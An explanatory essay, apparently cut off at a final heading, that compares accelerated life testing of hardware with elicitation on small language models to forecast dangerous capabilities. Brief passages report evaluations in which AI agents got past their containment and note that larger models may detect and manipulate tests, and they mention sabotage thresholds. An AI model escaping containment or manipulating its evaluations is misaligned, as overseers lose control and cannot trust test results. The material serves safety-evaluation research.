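# Capability elicitation on small models as accelerated life testing

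## How accelerated life testing works, and why AI developers want an equivalent

In accelerated life testing, reliability engineers run a product under harsher conditions than normal so that it fails early, then calculate from those failures how long it would last in normal use. They do this because many products last longer than a manufacturer could spend testing them. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite whose components have to work for 10 or 15 years, while the construction schedule may leave eight months for testing them.

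Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a similar timing problem. They want to know before they train a model whether it will be able to do something dangerous, such as manipulate people or break into computer networks. Testing the finished model gives the answer late, and the test can itself go wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite cybersecurity evaluations, run with the ordinary safeguards reduced or off, in which AI agents (models that act on a computer through software tools) got past their nominal containment or used an open network path to affect real systems.

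Small models and partly trained large ones are cheap, but they mostly fail at the tasks that worry people. Reliability engineers have the opposite problem, because a good part mostly survives on a test bench. They stress the part until it fails, then use the result to estimate how long it would last in normal use. A developer could similarly give a small model extra training, many attempts, tools or hints until the capability appears, then estimate how large a model would need to be to show it without help. The analogy may not hold. Predicting normal use from a failure under stress is harder than causing the failure, and engineers have spent decades working out when such predictions are justified.

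### Making a product fail sooner

The more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failure data needed to show that it is reliable. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as the paradox of reliability analysis. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures rather than the number of units tested, and the error shrinks as the square root of the number of failures. Five failures among 10 units therefore give a more precise estimate than two failures among 1,000. Memory chips can have failure rates measured in parts per million per thousand hours. At a rate of 10 parts per million, the expected number of failures from testing 1,000 chips for a thousand hours is 0.01.

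The simplest way to speed up a life test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a bearing in a washing-machine agitator with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. If the machine runs 16 times a day, it does 112 loads a week, fourteen times the normal rate, and the median bearing fails after roughly 10 months. The test removes only the idle time between washes. Engineers don't have to wait for every bearing to fail, so useful results can come within weeks.

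Even this method assumes that the number of loads a bearing survives does not depend on how quickly they follow one another. This is often roughly true. In a 1979 experiment on electrical insulation, raising the frequency of the applied voltage from 60 to 412 hertz shortened life by a factor of about 6.87, which is the ratio of the two frequencies. But a toaster has to cool down between cycles, or the test adds a heat problem that would not occur in normal use. Some photocopier components, by contrast, last for more pages when the machine prints faster.

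Products that run all the time have no idle time to remove, so engineers speed up ageing instead. Heat and humidity accelerate chemical processes, such as the weakening of an adhesive bond or the growth of a conducting filament across an insulator until it causes a short circuit. Engineers can also raise the stress directly, with higher voltage, higher pressure or wider temperature swings. A unit fails when its strength drops below the stress on it, so under higher stress it fails earlier in its decline. Some variables have both effects. Voltage, for example, can speed up an electrochemical reaction while also increasing the load on the material. Engineers may then know too little about the combined effect to build a physical model of it.

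### Estimating life, or only finding weak points

Engineers use "accelerated test" for two activities with different purposes, which Escobar and Meeker distinguish. Engineers run a quantitative test to estimate how long units will last at use conditions, the stress level at which the product will operate. They know in advance which failure mode (the mechanism by which the product fails) they are studying, and they have some theory or experience about how stress affects it.

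A qualitative test looks for a product's weaknesses and does not estimate its life. The best-known kind, despite its name, is highly accelerated life testing (HALT), in which engineers shake, heat and cool a product well beyond its normal range until it fails. After each failure, they look for the root cause and change the design if the same failure could happen in service. Sometimes it could not, and fixing it would waste money. Because the engineers change the design and choose the stresses for harshness, Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky at best to predict anything about normal use from the results.

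This distinction applies fairly directly to AI. Suppose a developer gets a small model to write a working cyberattack by giving it enough help. Like a HALT result, this shows that the model has the basic abilities needed. Only a quantitative test could estimate how much larger a model would have to be to write one without help.

### From the test bench back to normal use

A quantitative test needs an acceleration model, the equation that relates results under stress to results at use conditions. The most common one is also the simplest:

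T(x) = T(use) / AF(x)

Here T(x) is the life of a unit under test conditions x, T(use) is its life at use conditions, and AF(x) is the acceleration factor, or how many times faster the unit fails in the test than in use. At use conditions the factor is 1 by definition. In the washing-machine bearing test it is 112/8, or 14. Statisticians call this the scale-accelerated failure-time model because stress only rescales time.

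"Nothing else" is a strong condition because it means that the same factor applies to the weakest units and the toughest. If the factor is 50 and a tenth of the units fail within 100 hours on test, a tenth will fail within 5,000 hours in use, and if half fail within 400 hours on test, half will fail within 20,000 hours in use. NIST points out that engineers can check this by plotting the failures at different stress levels on the right axes, because the plots should run roughly parallel. Some products do not meet the condition. In metal fatigue, for example, lifetimes typically spread out more at low stress than at high, so no single factor converts one distribution into the other.

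For heat the usual acceleration model comes from the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who found in the late 1800s how the speed of a simple chemical reaction depends on temperature. If one such reaction drives the failure, the acceleration factor is

AF = exp[Ea × 11605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

with both temperatures in kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier that the reaction has to cross, in electronvolts (eV). The number 11605 is a physical constant that makes the units match. Ea depends on the material and the failure mode, and NIST gives a typical range from 0.3 or 0.4 up to 1.5 or more.

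Suppose an electronic part will run at 55 °C, and engineers test it in an oven at 125 °C. The difference between the reciprocals of these temperatures in kelvin (328.15 and 398.15) is 0.000536, and multiplying by 11605 gives 6.22. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the exponent is 4.35 and the acceleration factor is about 78. An oven test of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, therefore represents almost nine years of service. But the 0.7 eV is itself an estimate, and engineers often don't know it to within 0.1 eV.

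| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Time at 55 °C that 1,000 hours at 125 °C stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | about 42 | 4.8 years |
| 0.7 eV | about 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.8 eV | about 145 | 16.5 years |

The oven data are identical in all three rows. If the part has to last 10 years in orbit, whether six weeks without a failure cover the mission depends on the activation energy, which the test did not measure. Escobar and Meeker describe the same difficulty with a real product, an adhesive-bonded power element for use at 50 °C. Past experience put its activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. For a test at 120 °C, the acceleration factor is 12.9 at 0.4 eV, 24.5 at 0.5 eV and 46.4 at 0.6 eV. Because the activation energy sits in an exponent, a wider range of possible values makes the factor far more uncertain. Between 25 and 125 °C, NIST calculates a factor of 133 for 0.5 eV and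 17,597 for 1.0 eV.

Engineers can estimate the activation energy from the test itself if they test at several temperatures and see failures at more than one. One example is a 1990 life test of an electronic component known in the literature as Device-A. Engineers wanted to know whether it would meet its target failure rate through 10,000 and 30,000 hours of operation at 10 °C.

| Test temperature | Units on test | Failures |
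|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

The 10 °C row is the only one at use conditions, but it is nearly useless alone because zero failures in 30 units is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent over the length of the test. In the other rows, life shortens steadily as the temperature rises from 40 to 60 to 80 °C. The steepness of that trend gives the activation energy, and extending the fitted line down to 10 °C gives an estimate of life at that temperature.

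### What the translation takes for granted

Accelerated testing works only if stress speeds up the same failure mode that would end the product's life in service. NIST warns that a single acceleration factor will rarely cover more than one mechanism. Suppose the part in the oven example can fail in either of two ways, one with an activation energy of 0.6 eV and one with 0.8 eV, and that each takes 1,000 hours at 125 °C. In the oven they look equally important. At 55 °C the first takes 42,000 hours and the second 145,000, so nearly all parts in service would fail in the first way. An engineer who pooled the failures and applied the average factor would get a wrong answer even with good data. High stress can also cause failures that never occur in use.

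The form of the equation also matters, and ideally it comes from physics or chemistry. A real product usually fails through many steps, but if one slow step controls the pace, a simple equation for that step may be good enough. The finer details of such a theory tend not to matter much. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, the Arrhenius equation gives a factor of 491 and the Eyring relationship, a more elaborate version of it, gives 586. That difference is small compared with the error a wrong activation energy can cause. Without a theory, engineers use curves chosen only because they fit the data, and such a curve can fit very well within the tested range but give badly wrong predictions outside it.

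Some failure mechanisms have a threshold temperature below which they never cause failure. As the temperature falls towards that threshold, the time to failure goes to infinity. Engineers who tested only well above the threshold and fitted an ordinary Arrhenius line would wrongly predict a finite life for a part used below it. Something like this threshold comes up again with AI models.

Engineers must still extrapolate, because they test at one stress level and want to know what happens at another. The data rarely help to justify the extrapolation, because hardly any failures occur near use conditions to check a prediction against. Engineers therefore rely on physical knowledge or long experience with similar products, and they set limits on how far they will trust the result.

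### Accelerated tests of AI systems so far

Reliability engineers have already extended accelerated testing to AI, though for a different purpose. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reviews which classical kinds of acceleration apply to AI systems. Speeding up ageing mostly does not work, because software usually does not age. Raising the use rate does work, because a self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day will show its failures sooner than one that covers 20. For stress, the paper proposes difficult inputs, such as photographs of identical twins for a face-recognition system, and operating environments outside the range of the training data. It describes the key step, still missing at the time, as modelling the acceleration factor to link the test results to normal use.

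Five years later, Pan and colleagues extend the same scheme to agents, with stresses such as corrupted memory, malicious web content and injected faults. Their stated aim, which is closer to that of HALT than to estimating lifetime, is to see how performance degrades and to confirm that the controls catch and contain the damage.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, explicitly compares the method with electronics testing. The method sends a model the same safety-related prompts repeatedly, varying how random its answers are, and estimates the probability of an unsafe answer per attempt. Models that looked alike when tested a few times per prompt had substantially different failure rates when tested many times. Broadwater uses "accelerated" to mean gathering evidence faster, not wearing the model out.

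All three works concern the failures of a system that already exists. Pan and colleagues set capability aside, arguing that average benchmark accuracy measures what a system can do, not how dependably it does it. A developer who wants early warning, however, wants to estimate the capability of a model that does not exist yet.

### The terms of a capability test

Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Making both quantities 100 times larger takes 10,000 times as much compute, so developers would rather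 learn from the small model.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a text. The pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error, measured in nats, and lower is better. The error for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that followed. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.5 nats to about 22 percent. During training the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. A series of checkpoints from one large run can serve some of the same purposes as a family of small models.

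Testers can then use several techniques, together called elicitation, to get more out of a trained model than a plain question would. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples of the task. Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and looking for any success, since a model's output is partly random. A scaffold is a program that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of steps in which to work. Testers can also give the model part of the solution.

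The amount of elicitation testers apply can change the result a great deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2024 that on certain agent tasks the amount of elicitation mattered much more than the version of the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites that finding to argue that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test set-up. Reliability engineers likewise state the temperature when they quote the life of a capacitor.

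### What researchers mean by emergence

Developers would not need an equivalent of accelerated life testing if all capabilities grew steadily with compute. Some do, but others seem to appear suddenly, and these are the ones that cause concern. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Researchers still use this definition more than any other, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey that also covers work from 2026. Performance on an emergent ability stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs. The point of emergence is the scale, or the pretraining loss, at which performance first rises above chance.

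The standard example is three-digit addition, from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent, although the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. A developer who had seen only the two smaller models and extended their scores in a straight line against the logarithm of model size would have forecast 32 percent for the largest. Using a logistic curve, the S-shape usually fitted to proportions, the developer would have forecast 99 percent. Both forecasts are far from the actual 80 percent. Engineers who run accelerated life tests also have to choose the form of the equation, but AI developers have no underlying chemistry to settle the choice.

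Researchers soon disputed whether the jumps were real. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improve gradually when they get partial credit for each correct digit. Berti and colleagues doubt this, because partial credit may reward answers that merely look right. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as translation, where the jump persists under smoother scoring.

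More recent work suggests that both sides were partly right. In 2026 Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes, on tasks such as counting, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others did not, forming two distinct clusters. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose smoothly, while the typical result jumped. If this is common, a sudden leap on a graph may partly reflect luck, because a developer normally trains only one model of each size, whereas the engineers who tested Device-A put 100 units in the oven at 40 °C.

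Sun and Wang found in 2025 that the sharp transition disappears when enough models are examined together. None of twelve benchmarks showed it across two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models. But averages over thousands of different models are a poor guide to any single one, and a developer about to train a particular model needs a forecast for that model.

Pretraining loss may offer a way around the problem of size. In 2024, Du and colleagues followed three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through their checkpoints. On several benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose, and models of different sizes with equal loss performed about equally well. Loss would therefore be a natural scale for early warning, but a 2025 result shows that it can mislead. Elhady and colleagues continued training one 7-billion-parameter model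 in two ways, with Basque text alone and with Basque text plus some English. The two versions ended up equally good at predicting Basque, but the one that had seen English jumped by eight points on the benchmark questions within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar jump.

### Why a row of zeros has no slope

In the addition example, the developer could extrapolate from scores of 1 percent and 8 percent. The problem is worse for many dangerous tasks, because every affordable model scores zero and there is no trend to extrapolate.

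Suppose a developer trains three models, with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and gives each of them 200 attempts at some task. All 600 attempts fail. The success rate may be growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, from 0.001 percent for the smallest model to 0.1 percent for the largest, in which case a model with 10^24 FLOP would succeed 10 percent of the time. Or the rate may be practically zero at every size, including larger ones. The probability that all 600 attempts fail is about 80 percent under the first hypothesis and about 100 percent under the second, so the experiment barely helps the developer tell whether larger models could soon be dangerous or will never do the task.

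If a model fails all 200 attempts at a task, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.5 percent. Any trend a forecaster might want to fit could lie below that level. Chance-level scores leave the same uncertainty. If three models each score 25 percent on a test with four options per question, they may all know nothing, or the largest may know slightly more than the others, and a test of ordinary length cannot distinguish between these cases.

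A model can score zero on a plain test either because its success rate is too low for the test to detect or because the rate really is zero. More attempts help only in the first case. Schaeffer and colleagues found that small models that had seemed to score zero on arithmetic were above chance and improving when tested on enough questions. Gu and colleagues found an example of the second case in 2025, when they trained models on ordinary web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, which depended on the model's size, the models memorised essentially none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Under those conditions more sampling would find nothing, just as a longer test would never make a part fail if it were kept below the threshold temperature for failure.

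Device-A also had no failures at the one temperature that mattered. The engineers could still make a forecast because they had failures at three higher temperatures and an equation that connected the results. A developer whose small models never succeed has neither the data nor the equation. To forecast from small models, the developer would first have to get them to succeed sometimes, at more than one level of help, and would then need a rule for how the success rate changes as the help is taken away.

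## What stands for stress, failure and normal use in a test of a small model

To borrow the method of accelerated life testing, a developer has to match each quantity in a life test with one in a capability test. Life is the least obvious to match, because a trained model does not wear out. But Escobar and Meeker let "time" be measured on whatever scale suits the product, such as cycles for a bearing. For a model, the scale can be training compute. Models trained with little compute fail at a dangerous task, and at some point, as compute grows, one succeeds. That success corresponds to a product's failure. A longer life is better in both cases, because the unwanted event comes later.

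| | Life test of Device-A | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Test unit | A copy of the component | A small model or an early checkpoint |
| Stress | Temperature | Elicitation effort, E |
| Failure | The component fails | First success at the dangerous task |
| Life | Hours until failure | Training compute, C, at which a model first passes the task |
| Use conditions | 10 °C | The elicitation that the finished model will meet in practice |
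| Acceleration factor | Life at 10 °C divided by life on test | Compute needed without elicitation divided by compute needed with it |
| Acceleration model | The Arrhenius equation | A curve fitted to results from small models |

Two research groups have run experiments of this kind but did not describe them in reliability terms. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data to predict when larger models would score above chance with a plain prompt. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models varying amounts of help with each problem. They regard the number of samples and the amount of fine-tuning data as variables of the same kind.

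The developer applies the stress, elicitation, to a checkpoint taken at some amount of training compute, rather than using it to speed up training as heat speeds up a chemical reaction. Engineers do something similar when they take units off test at different ages and destroy them to measure how far they have degraded, but they get only one measurement from each unit. A developer can copy a checkpoint and test it at every level of elicitation effort, so differences between units do not affect the comparison.

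### Success as a function of compute and effort

Let P(C, E) be the probability that a model trained with C FLOP succeeds at the task when testers apply elicitation effort E. The values of interest are at large C, but the developer can afford to measure P only at small C, where it is zero unless E is high.

A single success may be luck, so the developer needs a pass mark, a success rate p at which the task counts as passed. In one test of light-emitting diodes, engineers similarly defined failure as a fall in light output to 60 percent of its initial value. None of the diodes dimmed that much during the test, so the engineers extrapolated each one's decline to estimate when it would fail.

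C\*(E) is then the smallest C for which P(C, E) reaches p, and the acceleration factor is

A(E) = C\*(0) / C\*(E)

Take an invented example with a pass mark of 10 percent. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the mark after fine-tuning, and the developer believes that this amount of fine-tuning has an acceleration factor of 5. The predicted compute for unaided success is 5 × 2 × 10^24, or 10^25 FLOP. (According to *AI Act Documents*, this is also the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.) If the developer is right, the surface might look like this:

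| Training compute (FLOP) | Success rate unaided | Success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^23 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 × 10^24 | 1% | 10% |
| 10^25 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 60% | 95% |

Each row has five times the compute of the row above, and the fine-tuned column is the unaided column moved up by one row. Fine-tuning therefore has the same effect here as multiplying compute by 5, whatever the pass mark. In symbols, P(C, E) = P(A(E) × C, 0), with A(E) = 5. This corresponds to the engineers' condition that stress only rescales time. The condition would fail if the fine-tuned model at 10^25 FLOP reached only 30 percent, because the factor would still be 5 for a pass mark of 10 percent but smaller for one of 60 percent.

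Van Adrichem and colleagues looked at something close to this condition when they drew lines of equal accuracy across their measured surface. For two kinds of hint, the lines were roughly parallel, so a given increase in help replaced about the same multiple of compute at every accuracy. They call the slope an exchange rate between help and scale.

In the invented example, the one successful test cannot supply the factor of 5, because the factor is the ratio of C\*(0) to C\*(E) and the developer has measured only C\*(E). The developer could estimate the factor by finding C\*(E) at several levels of effort and following the trend down to zero, as engineers did with the three hotter groups of Device-A. Another option is to use the factor measured on older tasks that models already pass both with and without help. Any error in the factor changes the forecast proportionally. A factor of 3 would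 give a forecast of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a factor of 10 would give 2 × 10^25.

### Which use condition to predict

A developer could use the invented table to answer two different questions. The first is at what scale a model will do the task unaided. To answer it, the developer extrapolates from the fine-tuned result down to E = 0 and gets 10^25 FLOP. The second is at what scale a model will do the task with all the fine-tuning that people can give it. Here E stays fixed, and any extrapolation is in C alone, down the right-hand column. The answer is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute of the model already tested, and the developer doesn't need the acceleration factor to get it.

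A developer who confused the two might conclude that the capability appears at 10^25 FLOP and release a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP without precautions, even though anyone able to fine-tune that model would succeed more than 10 percent of the time.

Engineers choose use conditions to match the stress a product will face in service, which is almost never zero. The adhesive-bonded power element, for example, had to work at 50 °C. Similarly, if attackers will fine-tune a model and run it in a scaffold, a forecast about misuse should assume that level of effort, called E_use.

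Some kinds of help still have to come off. Testers can show a small model part of a correct solution, but an attacker who already had the solution would not need the model. The developer then translates from the effort in the test to the effort in use:

C\*(E_use) = C\*(E_test) × A(E_test) / A(E_use)

Suppose a model of 5 × 10^23 FLOP passes the invented task with fine-tuning plus part of the solution, and the two together have an acceleration factor of 20. Unaided success would again come at 10^25 FLOP. For an attacker who can fine-tune, the developer divides 20 by fine-tuning's own factor of 5, multiplies the model's compute by the resulting 4, and gets 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The forecast that matters for misuse therefore also requires less extrapolation.

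According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the EU's code of practice must match their elicitation to both the capabilities of potential misusers and the context in which they expect people to use the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation by the range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", and counts versions with different fine-tuning or tools as versions of the same model.

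But attackers differ, so there is more than one E_use. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes them by skill at elicitation, expertise in the subject, and access to computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases one weapons threshold on what people with a basic technical background could do with a model's help, and another on what a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do. It also considers attackers who steal or modify a model's weights (its parameters). These attackers can fine-tune the model as they like, while someone using only a company's website may be limited to prompts. A developer would need a separate C\* for each kind of attacker.

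Unaided success is closer to the right target when the concern is the model's own conduct. Anthropic has a further threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage inside the organisations that rely on them. E_use is low in that scenario because nobody fine-tunes the model for sabotage or gives it hints, but it is not zero because the model would still have the tools and permissions that come with its ordinary work.

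"Unaided" is partly a convention. For Snell and colleagues it means a prompt with a few worked examples, so when they extrapolate to no fine-tuning, they stop at that number of examples rather than at zero. They and van Adrichem and colleagues both forecast unaided success, which makes sense for testing a method because they can check the forecasts against ordinary benchmark scores. The AI Security Institute sees promise in elicitation as a cheap "proxy" for future capabilities. For misuse, though, a forecast of unaided success gives a date that is too late.

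### Where the analogy strains

The Device-A units tested in the oven were copies of the part that would go into service, whereas a small model is not a copy of a large one. Metal fatigue testing is a partial precedent, since engineers break small specimens to predict the life of a jet engine's turbine disk. They need a further engineering model to get from specimen to disk, and the details of the models in use are usually proprietary. A series of language models that differ only in size and amount of training data is perhaps the closest equivalent of specimens of one metal. Snell and colleagues used such a series, and warn that their results may not transfer to models with a different architecture or training method. Of the five model families that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, only Delphi was built as a series of sizes with a single data recipe.

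Early checkpoints of the large run avoid part of this problem, since they are the same model at an earlier stage of training. But a checkpoint that has used 10^24 FLOP of a planned 10^25 is generally not equivalent to a smaller model that finished training at 10^24. Measuring training progress by pretraining loss instead of compute may help, since Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes gained about equally from fine-tuning at equal loss. A developer can then convert the forecast from loss into compute.

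Engineers also make predictions about whole populations of parts, but a developer usually trains one frontier model and wants a prediction about that one. The Delphi ladder has three models from different random starting points at each smaller compute budget, but only one at 10^23 FLOP. Repeating the small runs greatly reduced the average forecasting error in one set of experiments, from 10.2 percentage points with one model per budget to 3.3 with all the available models. However, this repetition cannot show how much the single large run might differ from a typical large run.

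Scale can also change how a model responds to the stress, which engineers call an interaction. If temperature and voltage do not interact, heat contributes the same acceleration at every voltage, and the engineer can multiply the two factors. The invented example likewise assumed that fine-tuning is worth a factor of 5 at every scale. Real models can break this assumption. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12 percent on school mathematics problems even when the prompt contained the whole worked solution with the answer removed, apparently because they could not use it. Adding an interaction term to the equation to fix this is risky. In one analysis of light-emitting diodes, such a term improved the fit at high stress but led to the absurd prediction that the diodes would fail sooner at lower temperature and current.

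A larger model may even react to being tested. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep meeting its own standard on sabotage, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Capacitors cannot react to a test, and a small model may be too weak to, in which case its results would not show that a larger model might.

The two kinds of test also differ in the stress they apply. Escobar and Meeker advise engineers to accelerate with the variables that cause failures in service. An oven, for example, ages a part with more of the heat that ages it in the field. But when a larger model succeeds unaided, the cause is more pretraining, and fine-tuning a small model is at best a substitute for that. This objection applies when the question is whether a larger model will succeed unaided, but it has less force when the question is what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning,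 because fine-tuning is then part of normal use.

### Using a curve without a law behind it

No theory like the one behind the Arrhenius equation connects elicitation with scale. Snell and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused, or it might bring out an ability the model already has.

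*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on image-recognition systems, treats this ignorance as a nearly fatal problem for accelerated testing. The paper argues that accelerated testing requires engineers to understand precisely why a product fails, and that a neural network probably fails through many interacting mechanisms. Testing is also a poor way to discover those mechanisms, because a biased test uncovers a biased set of failures. For example, testing a model only on well-lit photographs of animals does not show how it performs on dark ones. The paper is about proving that a system's error rate is very low, which demands more precision than an early warning does. But its point about mechanisms also applies to tests of small models, because a developer who does not know what makes a small model succeed cannot be sure that the same mechanism would work at a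 larger scale.

Developers can reply that engineers often work without a law too. Engineers routinely use the inverse power relationship, in which life falls as a fixed power of voltage, although it has no formal basis in the physics or chemistry of the failures it describes. For one type of insulation the estimated power is 9, so raising the voltage stress from 120 to 170 volts per millimetre shortens life by a factor of about 23.

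The reply is correct but incomplete, because engineers attach a condition. Escobar and Meeker accept an empirical curve for extrapolation when there is extensive experience with that combination of stress and failure mechanism. In a life test of metal springs, the estimated number of cycles by which a tenth would fail was 900 million under one form of the equation and 84 million under another. The data favoured the first form without ruling out the second, and the engineers preferred the first because they had experience with the same failure mode in similar materials. Experience with motor insulation is so extensive that one textbook author advises suspecting the data when they do not fit the Arrhenius relationship. An urgent need for an answer does not replace such experience. R. A. Evans, a critic within the field, wrote in 1977 that accelerated tests may be "the only game in town" but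 that this does not justify relying on them.

Evans later added that acceleration factors of 10 are not unreasonable, but that much larger ones tend to be imaginary. Some elicitation stays near that limit. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Hints can far exceed the limit. Without them, Delphi models began to score above the noise only at around 10^22 FLOP, but with half the words of a worked solution visible, models from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7 percent, which implies a factor of roughly a thousand. Forecasts based on hints still came fairly close in that study, so the hardware rule of thumb may be too strict for models, or the benchmark may have been easy to forecast.

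More experience would help settle this, and developers can collect it faster than satellite makers can. Large models now easily do many tasks that every model once failed, so a developer can go back to small models, apply the stress, make the forecast and compare it with what happened. Few such checks have been published. Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts on four standard benchmarks, and van Adrichem and colleagues on three. All were question-and-answer tests with known solutions. Neither group tested a dangerous capability, and by the engineers' standard, experience with school mathematics would not by itself justify using the same acceleration factor for cyberattacks.

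## Fine-tuning small models to bring a capability forward

Researchers have come closer to fitting an acceleration model for fine-tuning than for any other form of elicitation. In November 2024 Snell and colleagues proposed an "emergence law", an equation for how the point of emergence moves as a small model gets more fine-tuning data. They fitted it to small models that succeed only after fine-tuning, then extrapolated the curve to almost no data to forecast how larger models would perform with a plain prompt.

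### A hinge that moves

Snell and colleagues measure scale by pretraining loss, since models of different sizes performed about equally well at equal loss. The method therefore takes much less compute, because a developer can use checkpoints from a single run, which cover a range of losses, instead of training a family of models.

Their model of emergence is a line with one bend in it, like a hinge:

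Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score of a model that cannot do the task, and E is the point of emergence in nats. The score stays at B while the loss is above E, then rises in a straight line with slope A as the loss falls below E. (E and A do not stand for elicitation effort and acceleration factor here.) If guessing scores 25 percent, E is 1.8 nats and A is 100 percentage points per nat, models with losses of 2.0 and 1.9 both score 25 percent, and a model with a loss of 1.7 scores 35 percent. Earlier work found that an exponential curve describes scores well, but Snell and colleagues preferred the hinge because its corner marks a definite point to predict.

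On MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the scores of fine-tuned models kept the same hinge shape, but the corner moved to a higher loss, so scores began to rise in weaker models. If fine-tuning moves E from 1.8 to 2.0 in the invented example, the score of the model with a loss of 1.9 rises from 25 to 35 percent. More fine-tuning data moved the corner further.

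Adding five worked examples to the prompt barely moved the corner on MMLU. Prefix tuning, which trains a short string of artificial inputs without changing the model's own parameters, improved models that were already past the point of emergence but did almost nothing for the rest. A technique that improves strong models may therefore not work as a stress on weak ones. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the parameters, moved the corner about as far as full fine-tuning, even with the smallest possible correction. These results suggest that moving the corner may require changing the parameters, although Snell and colleagues did not try prompts with hundreds of examples.

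### From fine-tuning data to a forecast

The developer starts by fine-tuning separate copies of each small checkpoint on random subsets of the training data, from the full set down to a few hundred examples. The developer then tests each copy and records its score, the loss L of its checkpoint, and the number of examples D.

The emergence law connects D with the corner:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

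The developer fits k, α and C, where C is a loss, not an amount of compute. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so C is the predicted point of emergence with a single example. To forecast emergence with a plain prompt, the developer sets D to the number of worked examples in that prompt, which was five to seven in these experiments.

The developer never sees a corner directly, only scores on either side of it. Snell and colleagues therefore put the emergence law inside the hinge and estimate everything together:

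Perf = A × max(k × (log D)^α + C − L, 0) + B

The slope A is assumed to be the same for every amount of fine-tuning data, so more data can shift the curve sideways but not make it steeper. This closely resembles the engineers' assumption that plots of failures at different temperatures are parallel.

The fit gives more weight to the runs with little data because they are closest to the plain prompt. An optional term lets the floor rise a little after fine-tuning, since a model can pick up trivial patterns from the examples. On GSM8K, a model that always gave the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6 percent. With this term, the developer can also include the failures with a plain prompt in the fit, as evidence that the capability has not emerged yet.

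An invented example shows where the risk lies. Suppose two emergence laws both fit the results of a set of fine-tuning runs:

| Fine-tuning examples | Point of emergence if α = 2 | Point of emergence if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.20 nats | 2.20 nats |
| 2,000 | 2.09 nats | 2.08 nats |
| 500 | 1.99 nats | 1.99 nats |
| 5 (plain prompt) | 1.81 nats | 1.89 nats |

The two curves differ by at most about 0.01 nats where the developer has data, but their forecasts differ by 0.08 nats. Runs with fewer examples would help to separate the curves, but with too few examples the small checkpoints can't reach the corner. If the best small checkpoint has a loss of 1.90, the minimum calculated from the first curve is about 90 examples.

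To express this uncertainty, Snell and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of plausible parameter values, made a forecast from each, and reported the range containing the middle 90 percent of forecasts. The width of this range depends partly on a temperature setting that controls how far the draws can stray from the best fit. Without tuning, the draws were very implausible, so they tried seven temperatures and kept the highest one at which the draws still centred on the best fit. As a check, they refitted the law to 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and the intervals were fairly similar.

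### How close the forecasts came

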